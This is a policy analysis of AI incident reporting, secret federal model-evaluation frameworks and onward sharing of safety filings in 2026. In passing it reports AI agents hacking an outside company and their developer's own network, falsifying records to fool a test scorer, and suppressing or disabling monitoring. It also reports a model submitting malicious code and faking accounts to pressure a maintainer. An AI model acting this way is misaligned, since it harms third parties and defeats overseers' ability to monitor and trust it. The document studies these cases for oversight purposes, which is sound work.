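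Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee responsible for SB 53, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. It had been in force for seven months, but Cal OES's first annual report to legislators was not due until January 2027. She could not tell whether companies had reported nothing because nothing qualified or because they were ignoring their duty to report.

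In July, Arnold and Llerena examined whether the breach met the legal definition of a critical safety incident. They ruled out the three categories that require actual harm. That left the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer and applies only if three conditions are all met.

The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible but uncertain, because the models might just have used every available means to complete their task, and nobody had said publicly whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The August review strengthened the case that they had. About 7% of the records the reviewers examined contained falsified entries. However, the agents' recorded reasoning suggested they were trying to fool the program scoring the test, not OpenAI's staff. OpenAI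 could argue that this was not deception against the developer, while the state could reply that the scoring program was one of the developer's controls.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED treats this as excluding the breach, since OpenAI was running a safety evaluation at the time. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking within a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because a developer could otherwise avoid reporting almost anything a model did during a test.

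Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest part to satisfy, because a breach that injured nobody and did limited financial damage is much less severe than one that kills 50 people. OpenAI's August assessment makes it somewhat easier to satisfy, because it called the breach a "warning shot" and said that models were now capable enough for a real loss of control. A lawyer for the state could quote that as evidence of increased risk, although OpenAI could say it was describing the future.

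Snow may therefore have been right on 10 August, but his conclusion was less certain after the two reports came out. The timing also shows a flaw in the definition. OpenAI discovered the models' activity on 19 July, so any report would have been due in early August, about three weeks before the public knew that some agents had falsified records. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company may need to investigate before it can decide whether an incident qualifies, even though reporting is meant to give officials that information.

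A later event seems to fit the fourth category better. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Because the agents were in internal use, the exclusion for evaluations might not apply. Whether OpenAI also reported this to Cal OES is not public, and the public-records exemption would prevent a citizen from finding out by requesting the report.

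### OpenAI's proposed changes

According to Constantin, OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face. Because of the word "could", it might also cover some failed attempts, which officials would then hear about.

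But the definition would leave out incidents that affect only the developer, such as when the agents broke into OpenAI's own research network from 13 to 19 July and gained full control of a group of computers. It would also leave out some agents' ability to disable OpenAI's monitoring, and might leave out the hijacking of a website that held nothing confidential. Arnold and Llerena's broader definition would cover all of these.

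None of the changes Constantin describes would let the public read the reports. OpenAI may also have commercial reasons for wanting tighter rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a warning from Darren Kimura, chief executive of another company, that competitors might find the extra security harder to afford. Kimura's warning is a better reason to examine the cost of the security requirements than to oppose wider reporting, which is cheap by comparison.

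Legislators appear willing to go further. At another SB 53 hearing in late October, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Governments can also subpoena a company for information, whether or not an incident meets the definition in an AI law. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, although Alabama has no equivalent of SB 53. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, the state was investigating whether OpenAI had broken Alabama's consumer protection laws.

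California Attorney General Bonta also had authority under the binding agreement through which he had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review each model. By early September 2026, he had opened an investigation into the breach. His office also issued a subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

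Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the breach (quoted in Boone).

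The lawsuit made part of a confidential investigation public. Anyone can now read the state's allegations and OpenAI's response. A complaint gives only one side's account, but OpenAI can contest it and a court can test the evidence. If Cal OES had instead received a report and decided to do nothing, the public would not have known about that decision and could not have criticised it.

But compulsory process is slow. Nearly four months passed between OpenAI's first statement and the lawsuit, and the state still says in its complaint that the full extent of any violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency". If the state is right that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public or redacted material, the subpoenas added little to what the company had chosen to publish.

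More may come out if the case continues. California courts presume that filed documents are public, and a judge can seal one only to protect an overriding interest. But companies don't normally have to file everything they give the other side, and a settlement could end the case before the most useful documents reach the court.

The lawsuit may also discourage other companies from being open. Bonta's evidence against OpenAI included its October disclosure about its monitoring and a later research paper on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. A company that had published neither would have given him less evidence. But the risk of a lawsuit did not stop OpenAI from publishing its August report, which it released after 15 states had threatened it with scrutiny and one had sent a subpoena.

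### What a wider or more open law would have changed

SB 53's definition of an incident was probably too narrow to require a report in this case, and any report would have been confidential. The public would not have learned much if lawmakers had fixed only one of these weaknesses.

If California had defined incidents broadly but kept the reports secret, OpenAI would have had to send Cal OES four short items about the Hugging Face breach by early August. By then, it had already published more than that. A confidential report about the German website would have been more useful because officials might have learned of the incident months before Reuters revealed it, though the public would still have had to wait for Reuters.

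If the state had published every report but kept the narrow definition, and Cal OES had applied the law as it did in August, OpenAI would not have filed a report on either incident and there would have been nothing to publish. The best evidence against confidentiality in this case is therefore the public discussion rather than the missing report, because Hugging Face, journalists and outside reviewers each added or corrected something important in OpenAI's account.

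The public channel had unusual advantages here, though. Most victims of an AI attack could not write a 23-page technical analysis of it, and few incidents attract attention from reporters, 15 attorneys general and two research organisations. If the victim had been a small business that didn't notice the attack, publication would have depended almost entirely on OpenAI.

The case shows little about whether officials make good use of confidential reports. Cal OES had no mandatory report to act on, and OpenAI's private contacts with other authorities may have helped them protect people or may have achieved nothing. OpenAI did some of the work that supporters of confidential reporting would give to an agency. It told the maker of the flawed software about the vulnerabilities its models had found, and said it was notifying the other services whose accounts the models had used. An agency could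 have checked whether those warnings were complete and arrived in time. The case also does not show whether OpenAI would have been franker in a confidential report, because there is no such report to compare with what it published.

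## Secret federal decisions based on confidential model evaluations

Federal officials can examine frontier models more closely than any state agency can, because companies let them test the models directly. In 2026, the federal government also began to influence when companies released their models and to whom. It told its testers to stop publishing their findings and kept the rules for its reviews secret, so outsiders can't tell whether its decisions follow from the evidence.

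### The 2023 reporting rule

President Joe Biden's order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), briefly required companies planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the federal government. They had to describe their plans, their security, who held the model's weights, and how the model had performed in safety tests, but the order did not require them to publish any of this. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence and restricts the release of information that a company asks the government to keep confidential.

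In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty to report. Officials still had access to some models through voluntary agreements.

### CAISI's testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests.

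The programme grew under the Trump administration. On 5 May 2026, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could measure capabilities that the safeguards might hide. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

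This is much better evidence than the short summaries that California receives, since CAISI's staff can check a company's claims by running the model. But they depend on the company to tell them that a model exists and to give them the right version. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website on the three agreements without explaining why, which left the public with less information about them.

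### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials. The order doesn't mention CAISI and gives NIST only a consulting role.

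Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that would receive it early.

Under the order, the government's access lasts up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to the other trusted partners. The public could therefore get the model considerably more than 30 days after officials do, although news reports often describe the access as lasting up to 30 days before public release.

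The classified process covers only hacking. Under the order's wording, it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless the model was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service describes this as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as giving models human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks.

The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It neither requires nor forbids them to publish the framework or their reasons for covering a particular model.

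### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and gives national security as his reason.

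Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that foreign adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology, but argued that published findings help researchers inside and outside the companies. He also noted that CAISI had compared Chinese models with American ones and published security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so that businesses could avoid them.

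The DeepSeek reports are a good argument against a complete halt. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so anyone can run similar tests, and a report on those models reveals no American company's secrets. The government could have let CAISI keep publishing reports like these while checking its reports on American models for sensitive details.

### Decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department's export-control office gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court brief in the non-profit's suit for records on the framework, states that the office had never used its export powers for a comparable purpose. A group of trusted partners, which the government did not name,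 regained access to Mythos 5 first. The office lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its next models to partners the government had vetted, and OpenAI agreed without any public order. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to another model that month.

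It isn't clear that confidential testing determined any of these decisions. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the suspension, although Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model only days earlier. CAISI played only a minor role in the decisions about GPT-5.6.

Officials may not have relied on secret evaluations at all in June, and the public can't easily tell whether they did. The more usual worry is that officials will rely on evidence nobody else can check. If CAISI had published even a short summary of its findings, outsiders could have asked why those findings justified suspending the models on 12 June but not on 30 June. There may be a good answer, since Forlini reports that the government and Anthropic strengthened the models' security between those dates.

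CAISI's staff may also be losing some of their independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A tester who disagrees with the White House would have little protection if nobody else could see the test results.

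### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

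Some of the contents leaked. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework applied to closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't release) if they had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Protect Democracy's brief, which draws on Axios's reporting, adds that the government would keep a model in a high-security environment during its review, log access to it, and restrict the developer's own employees from using it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

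Companies outside the meetings couldn't know whether their next model would be covered, while larger rivals had helped shape the rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* described a problem for the government too, because a company that knows little about a voluntary review may decline to take part.

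In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September, and it remained so in mid-October.

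### The request for the records

Protect Democracy requested the framework from four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It argued that several groups needed the framework soon, including state legislators about to vote on AI standards, businesses making long-term investments, and independent researchers studying the same dangers.

The government sent 132 pages in mid-September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides reached an agreement in the lawsuit that month. The government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

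Its letter of 30 October, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), withheld all 30 relevant records in full. They came to 60 pages:

| Record | Length | Main grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal government deliberations |
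| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model | 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what the White House said in August. The exemption applies only to properly classified information, and the letter claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But when Axios asked about the framework, a White House official replied that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government may have classified the document later, or the official may have been speaking loosely. A judge could read the document in private and decide whether the exemption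 applies, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November, when the framework was still secret.

The 28 messages show how a company's confidentiality can also keep a government decision secret. The government says it chose the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had given it for national security purposes. A customer list can be a legitimate trade secret, but the government treats its own selection as part of the same secret, which prevents the public from checking whether it favoured particular companies.

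### The government's reasons for secrecy

The order presents early access as a way to protect important computer systems. If a new model can find flaws in the software that hospitals and banks use, early access could help them fix those flaws before criminals get the model. The order also set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Attackers could use a public list of trusted partners to learn which organisations had an unreleased hacking model worth stealing, and which had not yet been able to check their systems.

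There are also good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them without making it better at hacking in general. It could also train the model to score just below the threshold and avoid a review. Foreign governments could learn from the questions which kinds of attack American officials fear most.

These reasons apply less well to the framework. Under the order, it is meant to cover procedures and conditions, such as how the government will protect a company's intellectual property and prevent leaks by insiders. Officials could remove any passages that describe security measures in enough detail to help a thief. The government says it can't reasonably separate any part of the document for release, but people outside the government and the participating companies can't judge whether that is true of all seven pages.

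Details withheld from the public are not necessarily safe. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers could target the federal systems that hold them.

### Whether the voluntary review is a licence

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) argues that the administration has created a model licensing system in practice. Its open questions include which models the system covers, who can see the framework, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute similarly criticized the arrangement to Semafor as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

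The White House rejects this description. Its order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. In a social media post quoted in PBS News' *Trump signs executive order*, the White House said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

A company can legally decline the review, unlike a licensing requirement, but it may not feel free to. Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could get a model withdrawn worldwide within hours. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That gives the state leverage, which works better if companies don't know exactly what would satisfy officials.

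In some ways, the review gives companies less protection than an ordinary licence would. Licence applicants can usually read the criteria, get reasons for a refusal and appeal. Under the order, the NSA applies a classified test and doesn't have to explain its decisions, and companies gain no rights enforceable in court. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order because it was voluntary, but told PBS News he was concerned that it was vague about how the NSA would choose models.

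Still, the evidence for a licensing system is incomplete. The suspension of Anthropic's models came before the framework existed and relied on export law. The framework also excludes open models, so a developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to take part. The best test would be how officials treat a company that refuses a review, but the public might never learn about the refusal.

### The UK AI Security Institute

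The British government's testing body has been more open. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an account of an incident during its own testing in July. Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

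The account embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic, but it gave other testers a useful warning. Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident that month, so readers can compare the two. If a similar incident had happened at CAISI after June, an instruction to stop reporting on models might have kept it secret.

AI companies also disclose some of the British institute's work. Transformer found that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the institute discovered and none that CAISI discovered. CAISI may have made findings that stayed private. It also has far fewer resources, as the British institute has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff.

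The British example shows that a government can test frontier models and still publish some of what goes wrong. It is weaker evidence on whether a government could publish its reasons for blocking one. Like CAISI, the British institute has no direct regulatory powers. Mythos 5 was also already on the market when the institute published its account, so the institute had less to keep secret than it would with an unreleased model.

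### Whether outsiders could correct mistakes

Suppose a company gives officials a model to test for 30 days, and a few senior officials then decide whether to ask the company to delay the release. The company might supply an outdated version, the testers might overlook a capability, or the senior officials might misunderstand the results. The senior officials might also understand the results but decide for political reasons. In each case, people outside the process would have trouble finding out.

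If officials wrongly held back a safe and useful model, the mistake would be harder to find than if they let a dangerous one through. Attacks might eventually reveal that a model was dangerous, but few outsiders could use a model that was held back, so evidence of the mistake might never appear. Hospitals, for example, would not know that they could have used the model to find flaws in their software.

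Publication would let independent researchers check the reasoning, but it could also inform rival states and criminals. This risk falls once a model is on the market, but some remains because CAISI often tests versions without safeguards, which outsiders can't easily reproduce. Its results could show attackers how much they could gain by defeating the safeguards.

The government could reduce this problem by publishing its decisions while keeping its tests confidential. When it asked a company to delay or restrict a model, it could name the official responsible, the legal authority, the general type of danger, and whether the testers had agreed. It could delay the notice if even the model's existence was secret. In June, the government could have said publicly whether CAISI thought suspending Anthropic's models was necessary, without describing any attack. A notice like this would show whether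 officials had followed their own experts' advice, though it would not let researchers check the tests.

Checking the tests themselves would require people with access to classified information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch its errors. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

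These centres could catch technical errors without revealing the tests to attackers. They would be less likely to challenge a political decision, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

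## Passing safety filings to defence and intelligence agencies

California, New York and Illinois all let officials send AI incident reports to the federal government, and none of their laws limits what a federal agency may do with the reports. A report that a company wrote for a state emergency office could therefore reach the Defense Department or the NSA. Transferring a confidential filing from the agency that received it to another body is called onward sharing.

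### California's transfer clause

The version of SB 53 on CounselStack lets Cal OES or the Attorney General send two kinds of filing, incident reports and employees' whistleblower reports, to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". "Appropriate" applies only to state agencies, so on a plain reading any federal body qualifies, from a public health agency to the Navy.

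Officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security when they send a report. They don't have to record their conclusions, remove sensitive passages, or refuse to send the report if the risks are serious. The Act also doesn't require them to log the transfer, tell the company, or stop the recipient from passing the report on.

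The clause does not mention the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. A court would probably conclude that legislators omitted the summaries on purpose, since the legislators named the other two kinds of filing and wrote a need-to-know rule for the summaries. But that rule refers to "personnel" without saying whose, so Cal OES could argue that a federal weapons expert has a need to know. California's general public-records law gives this argument some support, because it lets a state agency share an exempt record with another government agency that agrees to keep it confidential, without losing the exemption.

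The clause also lets the state share an employee's report without removing the employee's name. If an engineer tells the Attorney General that a model their company supplies to the military is dangerous, the state could send the report, with the engineer's name on it, to the Defense Department, which is the company's customer.

The state's public-records exemption doesn't bind a federal agency that receives a report. A journalist could request the agency's copy under the federal Freedom of Information Act. The agency could probably withhold it as confidential commercial information, or on national security grounds if it had properly classified the report.

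California's incident reports are currently so brief that an intelligence agency would learn little from them beyond which company to contact. The summaries could contain much more information.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York allows more sharing than California. The reporting section of its law (New York State Senate, *Reporting*) lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". The section doesn't limit that phrase to American bodies. Officials "may consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, whereas California's officials must consider them. New York's public-records exemption, like California's, doesn't bind federal agencies.

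The Illinois General Assembly's text allows less sharing, since only incident reports may go to the federal government. However, either the emergency agency or the Attorney General can send one without the other's agreement.

The European Union limits the recipients more tightly. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators in non-EU countries with which they have an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena hope the United States will use this provision to learn about incidents reported in Europe. The AI Office could not use it to send a report directly to the NSA, which isn't a regulator. The agreement would determine what an American regulator could do with the report afterwards.

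| Law | What officials may pass on | To whom | Duty to weigh the risks | Limit on the recipient's purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports and employee reports | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Yes | None |
| New York | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Other governmental entities | Optional | None |
| Illinois | Incident reports | As in California | Yes | None |
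| EU, for transfers abroad | Confidential information, where necessary | Regulators in countries with a confidentiality agreement | The transfer must be necessary | None in Article 78(5), but an agreement could add one |

### The TRAINS taskforce

A federal taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), already brings civilian testers together with defence and intelligence agencies. It was established in November 2024 and is chaired by the office that became CAISI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

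The members work together to develop tests and assess national security risks in areas including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and "conventional military capabilities". A test of whether a model could help an enemy plan an attack also shows whether it could help the United States plan one.

TRAINS tests models and has no stated role in handling incident reports. But experts from other agencies who join CAISI's evaluations give feedback through the taskforce, according to NIST. If California sent CAISI a report about a model's hacking ability, NSA experts would be among the obvious people to consult. CAISI is also in a weak position to set terms for them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has no permanent leader and that the head of its parent institute is acting director.

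### Reporting directly to a defence official

Onward sharing may matter less if companies start reporting directly to defence officials. In May, NIST described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. In October, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards).

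*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days run until mid-February 2027. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that normally works with hospitals and power companies on cyberattacks, has had no visible part in the task force. Experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) think the task force could struggle to work with such organisations without the agency.

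The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. But its leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", and Michael, the official building the reporting system, has said he would use export controls and other powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls*.

SB 53 lets Cal OES accept an equivalent federal system in place of its own. If Cal OES approved Michael's system, a developer could report to the Defense Department instead of to California.

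### Why share filings with security agencies

The main argument for sharing is that federal security agencies know things that state officials don't. Suppose a company reports that its model gave a plausible answer to a question about nuclear weapon design. Much of the information needed to check that answer is classified under US law, so Cal OES staff can't see it without clearance. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories could easily check the answer.

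Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead in any serious national security case, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy. They think internal-use assessments are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security. They complain that state laws restrict the sharing of these assessments, which is true of California and Illinois but not New York.

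### How a safety report could be misused

Officials who read about a capability may want it, and this danger is greatest with security agencies. A military planner who read in a summary that an unreleased model had taken control of a simulated power grid might ask how soon the armed forces could have the model.

The military already uses these models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude during Operation Epic Fury through Maven, a system made by the data company Palantir. The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, according to a top official quoted in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency can seek that access without reading safety filings, but it could use the filings to learn which unreleased models to ask for.

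Software flaws are the clearest example of this conflict of interest. The NSA both protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, and once it reports a flaw to the software's maker, it cannot exploit that flaw for long. The agency kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. The NSA lost control of the tool, and hackers published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in Britain. If a state sent the NSA a report of a model exploiting an unknown flaw, the agency would have to choose between getting the flaw fixed and using it.

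Companies may also write less if they don't know who will read their reports. SB 53 sets no minimum content for the internal-use summaries, so a developer worried about military interest could leave out the results that would attract it. Few pilots were willing to report to the FAA under the early aviation scheme, which suggests that who receives a report can affect what people disclose. A developer that wants defence contracts might instead exaggerate what its model can do.

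### The 2015 cybersecurity sharing law

Under a purpose limit, an agency can receive information but use it only for listed purposes. The best American precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from lawsuits for sharing signs of cyberattacks, such as the address of a malicious server. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the protection extends to antitrust claims and to sharing between companies.

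Under the Act, companies send the information to a portal at the Department of Homeland Security. The portal automatically passes it to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Congress let the President authorise a second portal elsewhere in government, but not at the Defense Department or the NSA.

The Act controls what the recipients may do instead. Federal agencies may use the information only to:

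- protect computer systems and identify threats or flaws
- respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm
- protect a child from a serious threat
- prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes arising from those specific threats, or certain others, such as hacking, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets

Regulators generally can't use the information to punish a company for its lawful activities. The Act also requires procedures for auditing how agencies handle the information and for punishing employees who knowingly misuse it.

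Civil liberties groups objected in 2015 that the list was too broad, because it let police use the information to investigate crimes that had little to do with cybersecurity. The limits also did not prevent the later fall in participation. An AI law would need a different list, because the Act covers technical signs of an attack. It might apply to a model that broke into another company's servers, but not to one that could help someone make a pathogen.

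Purpose limits can also apply to mandatory reporting. Congress included a similar list of permitted uses in the 2022 law that requires companies to report major cyberattacks.

The 2015 Act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since renewed it for short periods, with some lapses, and it is due to expire again on 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House's annual defence bill would extend it for ten years but the Senate's would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, won't support a long renewal unless Congress also bars officials from pressuring social media companies over what users post.

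Michael Daniel, who leads an organisation through which companies share cyber threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new participants. He thinks the current definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but wants them to include AI-specific threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

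If the Act expires, its protections will still cover information that companies shared while it was in force. An AI reporting law should do the same, because otherwise an agency could wait for the limits to lapse.

### Written limits on federal use

State legislators could let officials share a filing only to assess a danger, warn the people at risk or fix the problem. They could also require any agency that learns of a software flaw from a filing to tell the software's maker promptly.

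A state can't regulate a federal agency, but it can refuse to send a filing until the agency agrees to its terms in writing. New York's 2019 Green Light Law similarly requires recipients of driving licence records to certify that they won't use them for civil immigration enforcement. The Department of Homeland Security retaliated in February 2020 by barring New Yorkers from programmes that speed travellers through airports, and didn't lift the ban until that summer. A federal judge dismissed a Justice Department challenge to the law in December 2025. A state that imposed similar terms on AI filings might well win in court but could face the same kind of retaliation.

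### Transfer logs and notice

A transfer log would record what the state sent, when, to whom and for what purpose, along with any later transfers. The federal Privacy Act of 1974 already requires agencies to keep similar records for at least five years when they disclose personal files. The Act protects individuals, not companies, so a developer can't use it to find out who has read its filing. A log can't prevent misuse, but auditors could use it to start an investigation.

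Notifying a developer before the state sends its report would let the developer correct mistakes or identify trade secrets. In an emergency, officials could send the report first and notify the developer afterwards. Notice would also make it easier to enforce a limit on what the report can be used for, because a developer can't object to how the Defense Department used its report if it doesn't know the department has it. For a whistleblower's report, the state should notify the whistleblower instead, since telling the developer could reveal who complained.

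### Bans on procurement and targeting

Legislators could also bar agencies from using filings to choose suppliers or to pick targets for surveillance, hacking or military attack. A complete ban on procurement use would go too far, because a department needs to know whether the products it buys are safe. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would direct the defence secretary to set reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Reports that a contractor gives its customer under such rules are a normal part of a sale, so the ban should cover only reports that a company had to file with a safety regulator.

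These bans would be hard to enforce, because officials can't forget what they have read. A purchasing officer who learned of a capability from a filing could later ask the company about it without mentioning the filing. Agencies could reduce this risk by keeping the staff who read filings away from purchasing and operations.

Lawmakers could also put the burden of proof on the agency. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that if the government compels a witness to testify under a grant of immunity, prosecutors who later charge that witness must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. Under a similar rule, an agency that sought a model described in a filing would have to show that it had learned of the model's capability some other way.

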